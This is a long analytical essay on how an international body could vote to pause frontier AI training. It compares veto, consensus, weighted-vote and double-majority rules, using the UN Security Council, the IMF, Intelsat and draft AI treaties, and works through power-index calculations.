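In the MIRI team's agreement, the technical body issues the order to pause, and it stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. Either country can stop a training run before it starts by withholding its inspectors' approval, but once the run has started, either can keep it going by vetoing a pause. China could protect a Chinese company's run even if the American inspectors had changed their minds about it, and the United States could do the same for an American company.

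Revising the compute thresholds is also close to making a finding, and it affects everyone. Under the MIRI team's proposal, the technical body would test models from permitted runs and use the results to judge whether the limits needed changing. Surprisingly strong results could lead to tighter limits worldwide, though either country could again veto them. In the book's treaty, a majority of the council would decide.

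The councils could also rule that a country had broken the treaty. Under the MIRI team's consensus rule, the United States and China could each apparently veto a ruling against itself. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, eight members could rule against either country. The commentary on that treaty's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* adds that the council could escalate its recommended remedies to the UN, where the matter could reach the Security Council, whose permanent members have a veto.

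### Proposals without a voting rule

Some proposals give an institution the power to stop training but leave open how it would decide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP and also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they require. The second prohibition depends on a judgement about capability that the treaty assigns to no one. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the compute threshold, and an agency that governments have yet to negotiate would adjust it. The agency could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

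Miotti gives neither the conference nor the agency a voting rule. The treaty borrows some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences decide by consensus. If governments copied that practice, every party could block a change. Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, so the conference could begin with two members that each hold a veto, and each country that joined later would get one too.

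The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes closer to creating a trigger body. Training above a compute threshold would require audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper's abstract doesn't specify how many institutes would have to agree. Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or similar bodies when the paper was written. If those seven had one vote each, blocking a pause would take four votes under a simple majority but only one under consensus. A proposal without a voting rule therefore omits much of what a government would want to know before accepting it.

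### Consensus at the Geneva weapons talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, operate by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' summary of Reuters' reporting, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The compromise left open whether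 any future measures would be binding, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties could have started negotiations, and 43 could have blocked them. If the roughly 100 supporters were all parties and had all voted yes, they would have won easily. Consensus is slightly less demanding than a unanimous vote, because a country only has to refrain from objecting. Even so, if each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of not objecting to a proposal, it would pass only 28% of the time.

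The governments that objected could accept weaker wording instead of rejecting everything, and the others preferred that to no agreement. A trigger body that worked by consensus would probably face the same pressure, even though it would be answering a yes-or-no question. Members who wanted to avoid a halt could propose more tests, or a statement of concern that stopped short of a finding, and training would continue in the meantime.

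This had happened in Geneva before. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that, after the 2021 review conference sent the issue of killer robots back to an expert group, the Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted willing states to reach their own agreement elsewhere and then pressure the rest, an approach that had largely worked for anti-personnel mines.

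The best argument for consensus is that a majority can't make a military power obey a treaty it refuses to join. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The same argument supports giving the United States and China a veto over an AI halt, since either could otherwise keep training frontier models outside the agreement. It is much weaker for giving all 128 countries a veto, because most of them have no frontier training to stop.

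## The UN Security Council and its 1965 enlargement

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each can veto any non-procedural resolution. The UN General Assembly elects the other members for two-year terms, and they can block a resolution only as a group.

Until the end of 1965 the Council had 11 members, six of them elected, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. An amendment to the UN Charter then added four elected seats and raised the requirement to nine votes out of 15, but kept the five vetoes. The Council has not grown since, so this is the only enlargement for which we can compare voting power before and after. The calculations below count a permanent member's abstention as a no, although in practice an abstention does not block a resolution.

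### The rule as a weighted game

The Charter sets two conditions, nine yes votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. A single quota can express both if the permanent members have enough weight. Give each elected member a weight of 1 and each permanent member a weight of $x$. The five permanent members and four elected ones must reach the quota $q$, but four permanent members and all ten elected ones must fall short of it:

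$$5x + 4 \geq q > 4x + 10.$$

It follows that $x$ must be more than 6. Rablen (2005), in *United Nations Security Council Reform*, takes the next whole number, 7, and sets the quota at 39. A lower quota would not work, because the permanent members and only three elected ones already have 38. The present rule is therefore

$$[39;\ \underbrace{7,\dots,7}_{5},\ \underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{10}],$$

and the same reasoning gives $[27;\ \underbrace{5,\dots,5}_{5},\ \underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{6}]$ for the old one. The number under each brace is how many members have that weight. The weights do not mean that a permanent member is seven times as powerful as an elected one.

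The weights make it easy to see who can block a resolution. They add up to 45, so if members with a combined weight of at least 7 withhold their votes, at most 38 remains, which is below the 39 required. One permanent member has a weight of 7, and so do seven elected members together. If seven of the ten elected members withhold their votes, the other eight countries cannot supply the nine votes a resolution needs, even if all five permanent members support it. In the old Council, five of the six elected members had to withhold their votes to block a resolution this way.

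By custom, three of the elected seats go to Africa, two to Asia, two to Latin America, two to Western Europe and its associated states, and one to Eastern Europe. The elected African, Asian and Latin American members therefore have exactly the seven votes they need to block. Half the elected members leave every year, which makes it hard to keep such a group together.

### What each member gained or lost

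A permanent member's vote decides the outcome when the other four permanent members and enough elected members vote yes. Before the enlargement, at least two of the six elected members had to vote yes, which could happen in 57 ways. Since then, at least four of the ten have had to, which can happen in 848 ways.

An elected member's vote decides the outcome only when all five permanent members vote yes and the resolution is exactly one vote short. In the old Council, this happened when exactly one of the other five elected members voted yes, which gives 5 swings. Now it happens when exactly three of the other nine vote yes, which gives $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ swings.

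The swings of all members add up to $5 \times 57 + 6 \times 5 = 315$ before the enlargement and $5 \times 848 + 10 \times 84 = 5{,}080$ after it. Dividing each member's swings by the total for that period gives the normalised Banzhaf figures in the table below.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, an elected member of the old Council had to be the seventh of 11 to join the yes side, with all five permanent members among the six that joined earlier. An elected member must now be the ninth of 15, with all five among the eight that joined earlier:

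$$\frac{1}{11}\cdot\frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 0.216\%, \qquad \frac{1}{15}\cdot\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{14}{5}} = 0.186\%.$$

The permanent members divide the remainder equally.

| | Before (11 members, 7 votes) | After (15 members, 9 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, each permanent member | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Banzhaf, each elected member | 1.59% | 1.65% |
| Banzhaf, all elected members | 9.5% | 16.5% |
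| Shapley–Shubik, each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Shapley–Shubik, each elected member | 0.216% | 0.186% |
| Shapley–Shubik, all elected members | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Power to act | 2.8% | 2.6% |

Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, uses the Banzhaf figures to conclude that the enlargement made the rule fairer to elected members. This holds for the elected members as a group, but whether it holds for a single elected member depends on which power index is used.

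Both indices show the elected members gaining as a group because the permanent members now need the support of four elected members in ten, which is harder to get than the two in six they needed before. As Rushdi and Rushdi observe, the ten elected members together still have slightly fewer swings than one permanent member, 840 against 848. But the six elected members of the old Council together had only 30, about half of a permanent member's 57.

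The enlargement increased the number of elected seats by 67%. Their combined share of power rose by 74% on the Banzhaf index, so each seat's share grew slightly. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the combined share rose by only 44%, which means each seat's share fell.

The two indices differ because they treat the permanent members' agreement differently. Under the Banzhaf assumption, the elected members vote independently of the permanent members and are most likely to split nearly evenly. When the permanent members agree, an elected member's vote is decisive if exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, compared with one of the other five before the enlargement. Three of nine is closer to an even split than one of five, so the chance of a decisive vote rises from 15.6% to 16.4%.

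Straffin's version of the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that everyone shares the same unknown probability of voting yes. Five yes votes from the permanent members are therefore evidence that this probability is high, in which case most elected members will vote yes too. Once all five permanent members agree, the chance that the other elected members leave the resolution exactly one vote short is 1.3% in the old Council and 1.1% in the new one. In a vote on test results, evidence that persuaded all five permanent members would probably persuade most elected ones too, so a single elected member's vote would be unlikely to matter.

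### Why the power to act fell

If every member votes by tossing a fair coin, all five permanent members vote yes one time in 32. The enlargement left that alone. What changed is the chance that the elected members then supply enough votes, which fell from 57 in 64 to 848 in 1,024, or from 89% to 83%. Multiplying the two gives the fall in the power to act:

$$\frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{57}{64} = 2.8\%, \qquad \frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{848}{1024} = 2.6\%.$$

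The vetoes limit the council's power to act far more than the elected seats do. If any nine votes were enough to pass a resolution in a council of 15, its power to act would be 30.4%, nearly twelve times the present figure.

The Council passes more than 2.6% of the resolutions it votes on. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011) note in *Squaring the circle?* that votes against a resolution are rare there, partly because countries trade votes in advance and seldom force a vote they expect to lose.

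Elected members also get more attention than their tiny voting power indices would suggest. Hosli and Dörfler (2017), in *Why is change so slow?*, quote a 2007 cable in which the American mission to the UN counted its votes. It usually started with six, from the United States, Britain, France and three other European delegations, and needed three more. The mission opposed enlarging the Council partly because it expected new members such as Brazil and India to be less sympathetic on the most important issues. The United States could veto what it disliked, but it still needed votes from elected members to pass what it wanted.

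### What studies of reform proposals find

Hosli and colleagues calculated the normalised Banzhaf index and the power to act for several proposals to reform the Council. They assumed that a resolution would still need about 60% of the votes unless the proposal set another figure. The table adds the number of members without a veto who could block a resolution together.

| Proposal | Members (with a veto) | Votes needed | Members without a veto needed to block | Banzhaf, each veto member | Banzhaf, each other member | Power to act |
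|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Council | 15 (5) | 9 | 7 of 10 | 16.7% | 1.65% | 2.6% |
| UN High-Level Panel, 2004 | 24 (5) | 14 | 11 of 19 | 13.6% | 1.68% | 2.1% |
| Russett, O'Neill and Sutterlin, lower quota | 21 (5) | 13 | 9 of 16 | 13.1% | 2.15% | 1.9% |
| Russett, O'Neill and Sutterlin, higher quota | 21 (5) | 14 | 8 of 16 | 11.2% | 2.74% | 1.3% |
| Brazil, Germany, India and Japan | 25 (5) | 15 | 11 of 20 | 12.5% | 1.87% | 1.8% |
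| African Union | 26 (11) | 15 | 12 of 15 | 9.0% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Van Herpen (no vetoes) | 24 (0) | 14 | 11 of 24 | none | 4.17% | 27.1% |

Every enlargement that keeps the vetoes lowers the council's power to act. The African Union's plan, which would give vetoes to six more countries, would nearly eliminate it. (The published table lists that council with 25 members, but its figures fit 26, which is also what the proposed seats add up to.) Under this plan, the 15 countries without a veto would lose most of their individual power, and 12 of them would have to act together to block a decision.

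The normalised index is misleading again in the two rows for Russett, O'Neill and Sutterlin. Each elected member has the same number of swings whether the quota is 13 or 14. Its share rises from 2.15% to 2.74% at the higher quota only because the permanent members lose swings.

Banzhaf figures are also the same for a permanent seat without a veto as for an elected seat, since each has one vote. A plan led by Italy for ten more elected seats therefore gets the same figures as the rival plan from Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, if the quota is the same. Yet a country that always has a seat has more influence over the years than one that is rarely elected. Rablen put the average country's chance of being an elected member in any given year at about 5%.

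Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, allow for this. They simulated 100,000 years of elections to estimate how often each country would sit on the Council, and combined this with the country's voting power as a member. They then assessed how equally influence would be shared among citizens of different countries and regions. They also let members abstain, and calculated the chance that a resolution passes if each member is equally likely to vote for it, vote against it or abstain. Under the present rule that chance is 1%, which is not comparable with the 2.6% above.

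Many proposals change the rules and enlarge the Council at once, so Gould and Rablen first tested each change to the rules in a council that stayed at 15. Only two of the eight changes improved both equality and the chance of passing a resolution:

- If the European Union had one permanent seat in place of the British and French ones, the chance would rise to nearly 1.7%. (The proposal dates from before Britain left the EU.)
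- If it took two permanent members to veto a resolution, the chance would rise to 2.21%.

Turning six elected seats into veto seats would cut the chance of passing a resolution to 0.2% and make influence less equal overall. Redrawing the regional groups would make influence more equal without changing that chance. Longer terms, renewable seats, rotating seats and new permanent seats without a veto would also leave the chance unchanged, but would make influence less equal. As elected members are added, equality improves by less and less, and more resolutions fail.

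The two-country veto raises the power to act even more in the simpler yes-or-no game, from 2.6% to 12.3%, because a single permanent member's abstention no longer counts as a block. But Gould and Rablen see little chance that any permanent member would give up its own veto, or that Britain and France would merge theirs.

An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any permanent member can block it, and so can any 65 countries. Hosli and Dörfler measure how hard a two-thirds majority is to reach by calculating the "power to act", which is the probability that a proposal passes if each member is equally likely to vote for or against it. They put it at 1.2% when the UN had 51 members and 0.032% when it had 101. For 193 members they print 0.000002%, which appears to be a proportion with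 a percentage sign attached. The correct figure is about 0.0002%, before counting the five vetoes. Countries don't vote at random, so these are not realistic odds of an amendment passing, but they correctly show that the Charter became harder to amend as more countries joined.

### If the Council ruled on AI findings

Under the present rule, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States could each block a finding about any model. The United States and China could therefore block findings about their own companies' models. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a fact-finding inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria.

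The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how large this drawback is. In it, each member votes yes with a probability of 80% if a model has crossed the capability threshold and 40% if it has not.

| Rule for 15 members | Power to act | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, five vetoes | 2.6% | 67.3% | 0.6% |
| Nine votes, vetoes for the United States and China only | 12.5% | 36.4% | 3.7% |
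| Nine votes, no vetoes | 30.4% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Twelve votes, no vetoes | 1.8% | 35.2% | 0.2% |

The Security Council's rule is more likely than a plain twelve-vote requirement both to miss a real crossing and to declare a false one. One mistaken permanent member can defeat a finding that the other 14 members support, whereas it takes four mistaken members to defeat one under the twelve-vote rule. Even if each permanent member recognised a crossing 95% of the time, the five would fail to agree on it in 23% of cases. The comparison also shows that the power to act is a limited measure, because the twelve-vote rule scores lower on it but misses far fewer real crossings.

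This assumes that members vote honestly on the evidence. A government determined to protect its own company might vote no whatever the tests showed. If it had a veto, the finding would always fail. Under the twelve-vote rule, the other 14 members, each still 80% accurate, would pass a correct finding 45% of the time.

Accuracy is a poor reason for copying the Council. A better reason is that the great powers insisted on a veto in 1945, and the United States and China might do so again. Giving vetoes only to those two would nearly halve the chance of missing a threshold crossing, but would make false findings more common. Britain, France and Russia would have to accept a lower status than they have on the Council, and Russia in particular might refuse.

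Even if all five permanent members agreed that a model was dangerous, seven elected members could still block the finding. Countries without frontier AI companies might do so if they thought a halt would preserve the leading countries' advantage, or they might use their votes to bargain for access to the technology.

If a panel's finding stood unless the Council overturned it, the rule for keeping the halt would be the dual game, with the same weights but a quota of 7. Any one permanent member, or any seven elected members together, could then keep a halt in force. France, for example, could keep American and Chinese training runs halted even if the other 14 members wanted them to resume.

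Under the UN Charter, the Council can make procedural decisions with any nine votes, so permanent members cannot veto them. A government might argue that declaring a threshold crossed is procedural because it only opens a debate about a halt. That argument would probably fail in the existing Council because, as Gould and Rablen point out, a permanent member can also veto the decision to treat a question as procedural. A new treaty could avoid the dispute by listing threshold findings as procedural matters, if the countries that wanted vetoes were willing to sign it.

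## Votes weighted by share of AI compute

A treaty can give the United States and China vetoes, without naming either country, by tying each member's votes to its share of the world's AI compute (the chips that train and run AI models). Any member with a large enough share can then block a finding alone. None of the draft treaties described so far includes this rule, but it would appeal to the governments whose agreement matters most, because they would get most of the votes.

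### When a large share becomes a veto

Suppose that the members hold $W$ votes in all, that member $i$ holds $w_i$ of them, and that a finding needs $q$. The member is a dictator if it can reach the quota alone and all the others together cannot:

$$w_i \geq q > W - w_i .$$

When the quota is more than half the votes, only the first inequality needs checking, because a member that reaches it alone leaves less than half the votes for everyone else.

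The test for a veto member is easier to meet. The others only have to fall short without it, so that $W - w_i < q$. No member has a veto, therefore, as long as every member satisfies

$$w_i \leq W - q .$$

A member has a veto if its share of the votes is greater than 100% minus the quota. If a finding needs two thirds of the votes, a member with more than one third has a veto, and if it needs 85%, a member with more than 15% has one. A small country that asks for a higher quota to protect itself from the large ones may give vetoes to more of them.

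### Who has the compute

The latest estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI. According to its October 2026 analysis of customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as the Taipei journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is smaller because it relies more on weaker chips.

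An older estimate, made by Epoch AI in May 2025, covers GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. It put the American share of their performance at about three quarters and China's at 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and because outsiders know little about China's computing infrastructure.

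Both estimates count chips by location, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't settle who uses it, because customers elsewhere can rent it through the cloud. Counting by owner instead gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But ownership doesn't settle who benefits, since most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use.

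### An example with seven members

In an example based on the May 2025 figures, the United States has 75 votes, China has 15, and five other countries have 2 each, for a total of 100.

| Quota | Banzhaf, United States | Banzhaf, China | Banzhaf, each of the five | Power to act | Veto members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | United States (dictator) |
| 76 | 91.3% | 1.45% | 1.45% | 49.2% | United States |
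| 80 | 51.1% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 37.5% | United States |
| 84 | 47.8% | 44.9% | 1.45% | 25.8% | United States |
| 86 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | United States and China |

At a quota of 67, the United States is a dictator, and China is as much a dummy as the five small countries.

At a quota of 76, the United States needs one partner, and any of the other six members will do. Those six can vote in 64 combinations, and the American vote decides the outcome in all of them except the one in which none of the six votes yes. The vote of any other member, including China, is decisive only when the United States votes yes and the other five vote no. Each of the six therefore has one swing, against 63 for the United States, and China's 13 extra votes give it no more voting power than a small country has.

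They begin to count at 78, where China can still supply the missing votes alone but a single small country cannot. At 80, the United States needs either China or three of the five small countries. At 84, it needs either China or all five. At 86, it needs China, because the United States and the five small countries have only 85 votes together. The United States and China have 90 votes together and can pass a finding on their own, so the small countries become dummies. The small countries' combined share of power drops from 32% at a quota of 80 to zero at 86.

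Quotas in the middle of this range favor the United States over China. At 80, the United States can block any finding about an American model, but it can pass one about a Chinese model with the help of three small countries. China would have good reason to stay out of such a body. A quota of 86 gives both countries a veto, but the other members' votes no longer affect the outcome.

To remove the American veto under a two-thirds rule, the treaty would have to cap each member at a third of the votes. The cap has to apply to the votes that remain after the cut. If the treaty reduced the United States to 33 votes and left the others alone, the total would fall to 58 and the United States would still have 57% of it. With the five small countries at 2 votes each, both large countries have to come down to 10, which gives

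$$[20;\ 10, 10, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2].$$

Now the United States and China can pass a finding together, and either can pass one with the support of all five small countries. No country has a veto. But the United States has gone from 75 votes to 10 and China from 15 to 10, so the votes barely reflect shares of compute. It is difficult to see why the United States would agree to this.

### The International Monetary Fund

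The IMF has used weighted votes for decades, though its weights are much less unequal than shares of AI compute. Each member has the same number of basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's reserve asset) in its financial contribution. This gives the United States 16.49% of the votes on the Board of Governors. Most decisions need a simple majority, but some important ones need 85%. The other 190 members have only 83.51%, so the United States can veto those decisions. It would lose the veto if its share fell to 15%.

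An 85% rule also lets small groups block decisions. Japan has 6.14% of the votes and China 6.08%, so together they need only one of Germany, France, Britain or Italy to exceed 15%.

Under an 85% rule, the normalised Banzhaf index barely reflects the American advantage. Petróczy finds that the United States has 23.26% of the power under a simple majority but only 2.90% under the 85% rule, the same to two decimal places as Japan, China and Germany. Under the coin-toss assumption, coalitions seldom reach 85%, and those that do usually only just reach it, so nearly all of them would fail without Germany's 5%, just as they would without America's 16%. But the United States can block any proposal alone, which Germany cannot, and that difference, though small in the index, is what matters for a body that declares findings.

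Petróczy mainly asks which quota would make each member's power match its share of the votes. The closest match is at 58% or 59%, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, and no member's power differs from its share of the votes by more than about 3% of that share. The body's power to act is then 26%. The United States would lose its veto at that quota, but it could block the change because amending the IMF's founding agreement takes 85% of the votes.

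The same method works badly when votes are based on compute. In the seven-member example, the quota above half that brings power closest to vote share is 78, which gives the United States 69.0% of the power, China 7.1% and each small country 4.8%. China has less than half the power that would be proportional to its 15 votes, and each small country has more than double its proportional share.

Petróczy also cites a formula by Ruff, who in 2009 proposed a quota of

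$$q^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum w_i^2}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is now each member's share of the votes. (The study prints the formula without the squares, but its result for the IMF, 60.91%, requires them.) For the compute example the formula gives 88%, a quota at which the United States and China share all the power and the other five have none. Adjusting the quota can correct modest gaps between votes and power, as at the IMF, but it cannot do much when one member has three quarters of the votes.

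### Square roots

The alternative is to change the weights. Penrose proposed that a country's voting power in an international assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. His reasoning starts with the citizen. Suppose that a country has $K$ voters who each toss a coin, and that its government follows the majority. One citizen's vote then decides what the government does with a probability of about

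$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi K}} .$$

If one country has four times as many people as another, each of its citizens therefore has half the chance of deciding their government's position. To give citizens of both countries the same influence over the assembly, the larger country's government needs twice the voting power there, not four times.

Penrose's rule concerns voting power, so a treaty still needs a quota at which each member's share of the power matches its share of the votes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that a quota of 62% did this for the 25 countries of the European Union in 2004. Germany would have had 10.37% of the votes and 10.36% of the power, and the match was about as close for the other countries. The council's power to act would have been 16.6%, compared with 3.6% under the EU rules of the time.

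None of this applies to compute, because a country's chips are not voters who elect its government. Weighting votes by the square root of compute could still serve as a rough compromise between equal and proportional votes. In the seven-member example, it would give the United States 44% of the votes, China 20% and the others 7% each. The United States would no longer be a dictator at a two-thirds quota, but it would keep its veto at any quota above about 56%.

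If Penrose's rule were applied to population, as he intended, instead of compute, China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, would both have about twice as many votes as the United States. His argument also depends on each government voting as most of its citizens wish. That was a reasonable assumption for the European Union, where every government answers to an electorate, but it describes China poorly.

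### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with votes that depend on investment. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can, and more cheaply. He models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. He gives the details to make the idea concrete and expects many of them to be wrong.

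The project is meant to build AI, so it is not a trigger body. But its members would agree to stop frontier training outside it, so pausing the project would pause frontier training in all of their countries. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He divides the equity as follows.

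| Holder | Equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Only if a country holds it |

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has. MacAskill's list of major decisions that need more includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what constraints to put on its goals, but not whether to pause. As the proposal stands, the United States could therefore pause the project against the wishes of every other member, or prevent a pause that all of them wanted.

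Other members might gain a say through the "responsible scaling policy" that the draft treaty in the appendix requires the project to follow. This is a set of rules that ties further development to safeguards, and members must agree on it by two thirds of the votes. If the policy required a pause at some level of ability, the project would have its own capability-triggered halt, but the draft doesn't assign anyone to judge when a model has reached that level. It does let an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived, but that decision only starts a five-year deadline for replacing the interim treaty.

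Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. Whether the United States can supply two thirds alone depends on how much of the equity carries votes:

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Further equity needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | None |
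| The founders' equity only | 77.6% | None |

In the third row, the United States has 52 of the 77 points of equity that carry votes, just over two thirds. By weight alone, it would be a dictator on major decisions.

MacAskill writes that the United States would have 52% of the votes, but that is right only if all the equity carries votes, and he bars companies and individuals from voting their shares. He also plans to sell 23% of the equity in stages, so at the start nobody would hold that part. The United States' 52% would be about 67.5% of the remaining 77%, just over the two thirds needed to decide major questions. Unless that threshold is two thirds of all equity, sold or not, the United States could decide those questions with its own votes in the project's early days, when members would be choosing a company to build the AI and agreeing on the scaling policy.

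How soon this would change depends on whether the 10% equity for countries in good standing carries votes. Those countries include ones outside the project that have agreed not to train frontier models. If the equity carries votes, the United States needs a partner once other countries have bought slightly more than 1 point of the 23. Otherwise, it needs one only after they have bought slightly more than 11. It seems more likely that the equity carries no votes, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

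As a further safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight, however much equity it held. The draft treaty omits this requirement and sets only a threshold of two thirds of the votes, so the two versions differ on whether the United States could ever act alone. MacAskill also wants kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of every founding country. If one leader could use a switch without the others' consent, each founder could stop the project without a vote.

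The original Intelsat limited American dominance more simply. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. The United States would always need partners on those decisions, however the shares changed, whereas under a two-thirds requirement it could act alone if its share grew large enough.

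For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. A trigger body could use a similar rule to stop a small group from delaying a finding indefinitely, although the rule would not overcome a member's veto. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

### Disputed counts and shifting shares

Intelsat based its votes on telephone traffic and counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico added to the American total. Governments negotiating over compute would have many more such definitions to argue about.

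Rented chips are probably the most important. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China rents two fifths of its AI compute through the cloud. If the 10% of world compute located in China is the other three fifths, China uses about 17% of the world's compute, though the two estimates come from different sources and may not fit together exactly. At any quota from 84% to 90%, China would have a veto if votes were weighted by compute used, but not if they were weighted by compute located in each country. Counting by location would favour countries that host data centres for others. Singapore and Malaysia are the third- and fourth-largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, and Chinese companies rent capacity in the region.

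To get votes for smuggled chips, China would have to admit to having them. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and their median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records are also an unreliable guide to how many chips were smuggled. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports.

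A body could also weight votes by each member's share of the computation used to train well-known models. Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for almost all of this computation, so the other members would have almost no votes.

Even with an agreed definition, the shares would change over time. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. In a trigger body with a two-thirds quota and votes based on each year's new compute, the United States would have gone from veto member to dictator in 2025 without any change to the rules.

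China's future share is uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its current share at about 11%, measured by electrical capacity, and assumes that it will rise to about 15% by 2031. At a quota of 86%, a 15% share would give China a veto, which it does not have now. But Epoch AI's researchers expect Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

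Much of the distribution of AI compute depends on American policy. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and a new rule also limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could reduce China's votes by tightening its export rules. Any member could also gain votes by buying more chips, an awkward incentive in a body meant to restrain an AI race.

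A member of a weighted body can lose votes and gain power, as Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 for bodies of seven or more members. Petróczy notes that a later study found 38 countries in this position under a proposed change to the IMF's rules. It can also happen in the seven-member example with a quota of 80. Suppose the American share falls from 75 to 70 and China's from 15 to 14, while the five small countries rise from 2 to 3.2 each. To reach the quota, the United States now needs China or four small countries, where three used to be enough. China's share of power rises from 17.0% to 31.0%, and each small country's falls from 6.4% to 4.8%.

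Freezing the votes when the treaty is signed would avoid these surprises, but the weights would soon stop reflecting who has the compute. The IMF revises its members' shares from time to time, and they still differ substantially from what its own economic formula would give. Intelsat's members updated their votes regularly but, from 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. In a trigger body, a member with 40% of the votes could not block a finding alone under a simple majority, but could if findings needed two thirds of the votes.

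## Double majorities and separate chambers

A treaty can combine one vote per country with votes weighted by compute by requiring a finding to pass under both, a rule known as a double majority. Alternatively, it can divide members into groups, known as chambers, and require a finding to win enough votes in each. The founders' test in MacAskill's proposed AGI project would give the project a double majority rule.

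A second test usually makes blocking easier, and never harder. A coalition must pass both tests to win but needs to defeat only one of them to block. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the winning coalitions under each test alone, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the blocking coalitions, then the combined rule has

$$W = W_1 \cap W_2, \qquad B = B_1 \cup B_2 .$$

Suppose A and B form one chamber, C and D form another, and a proposal needs at least one yes vote from each. Twelve of the 16 coalitions satisfy the first chamber's test and twelve satisfy the second's, but only nine satisfy both. The number of blocking coalitions rises from four under either test alone to seven under both.

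### Rules that no set of weights can reproduce

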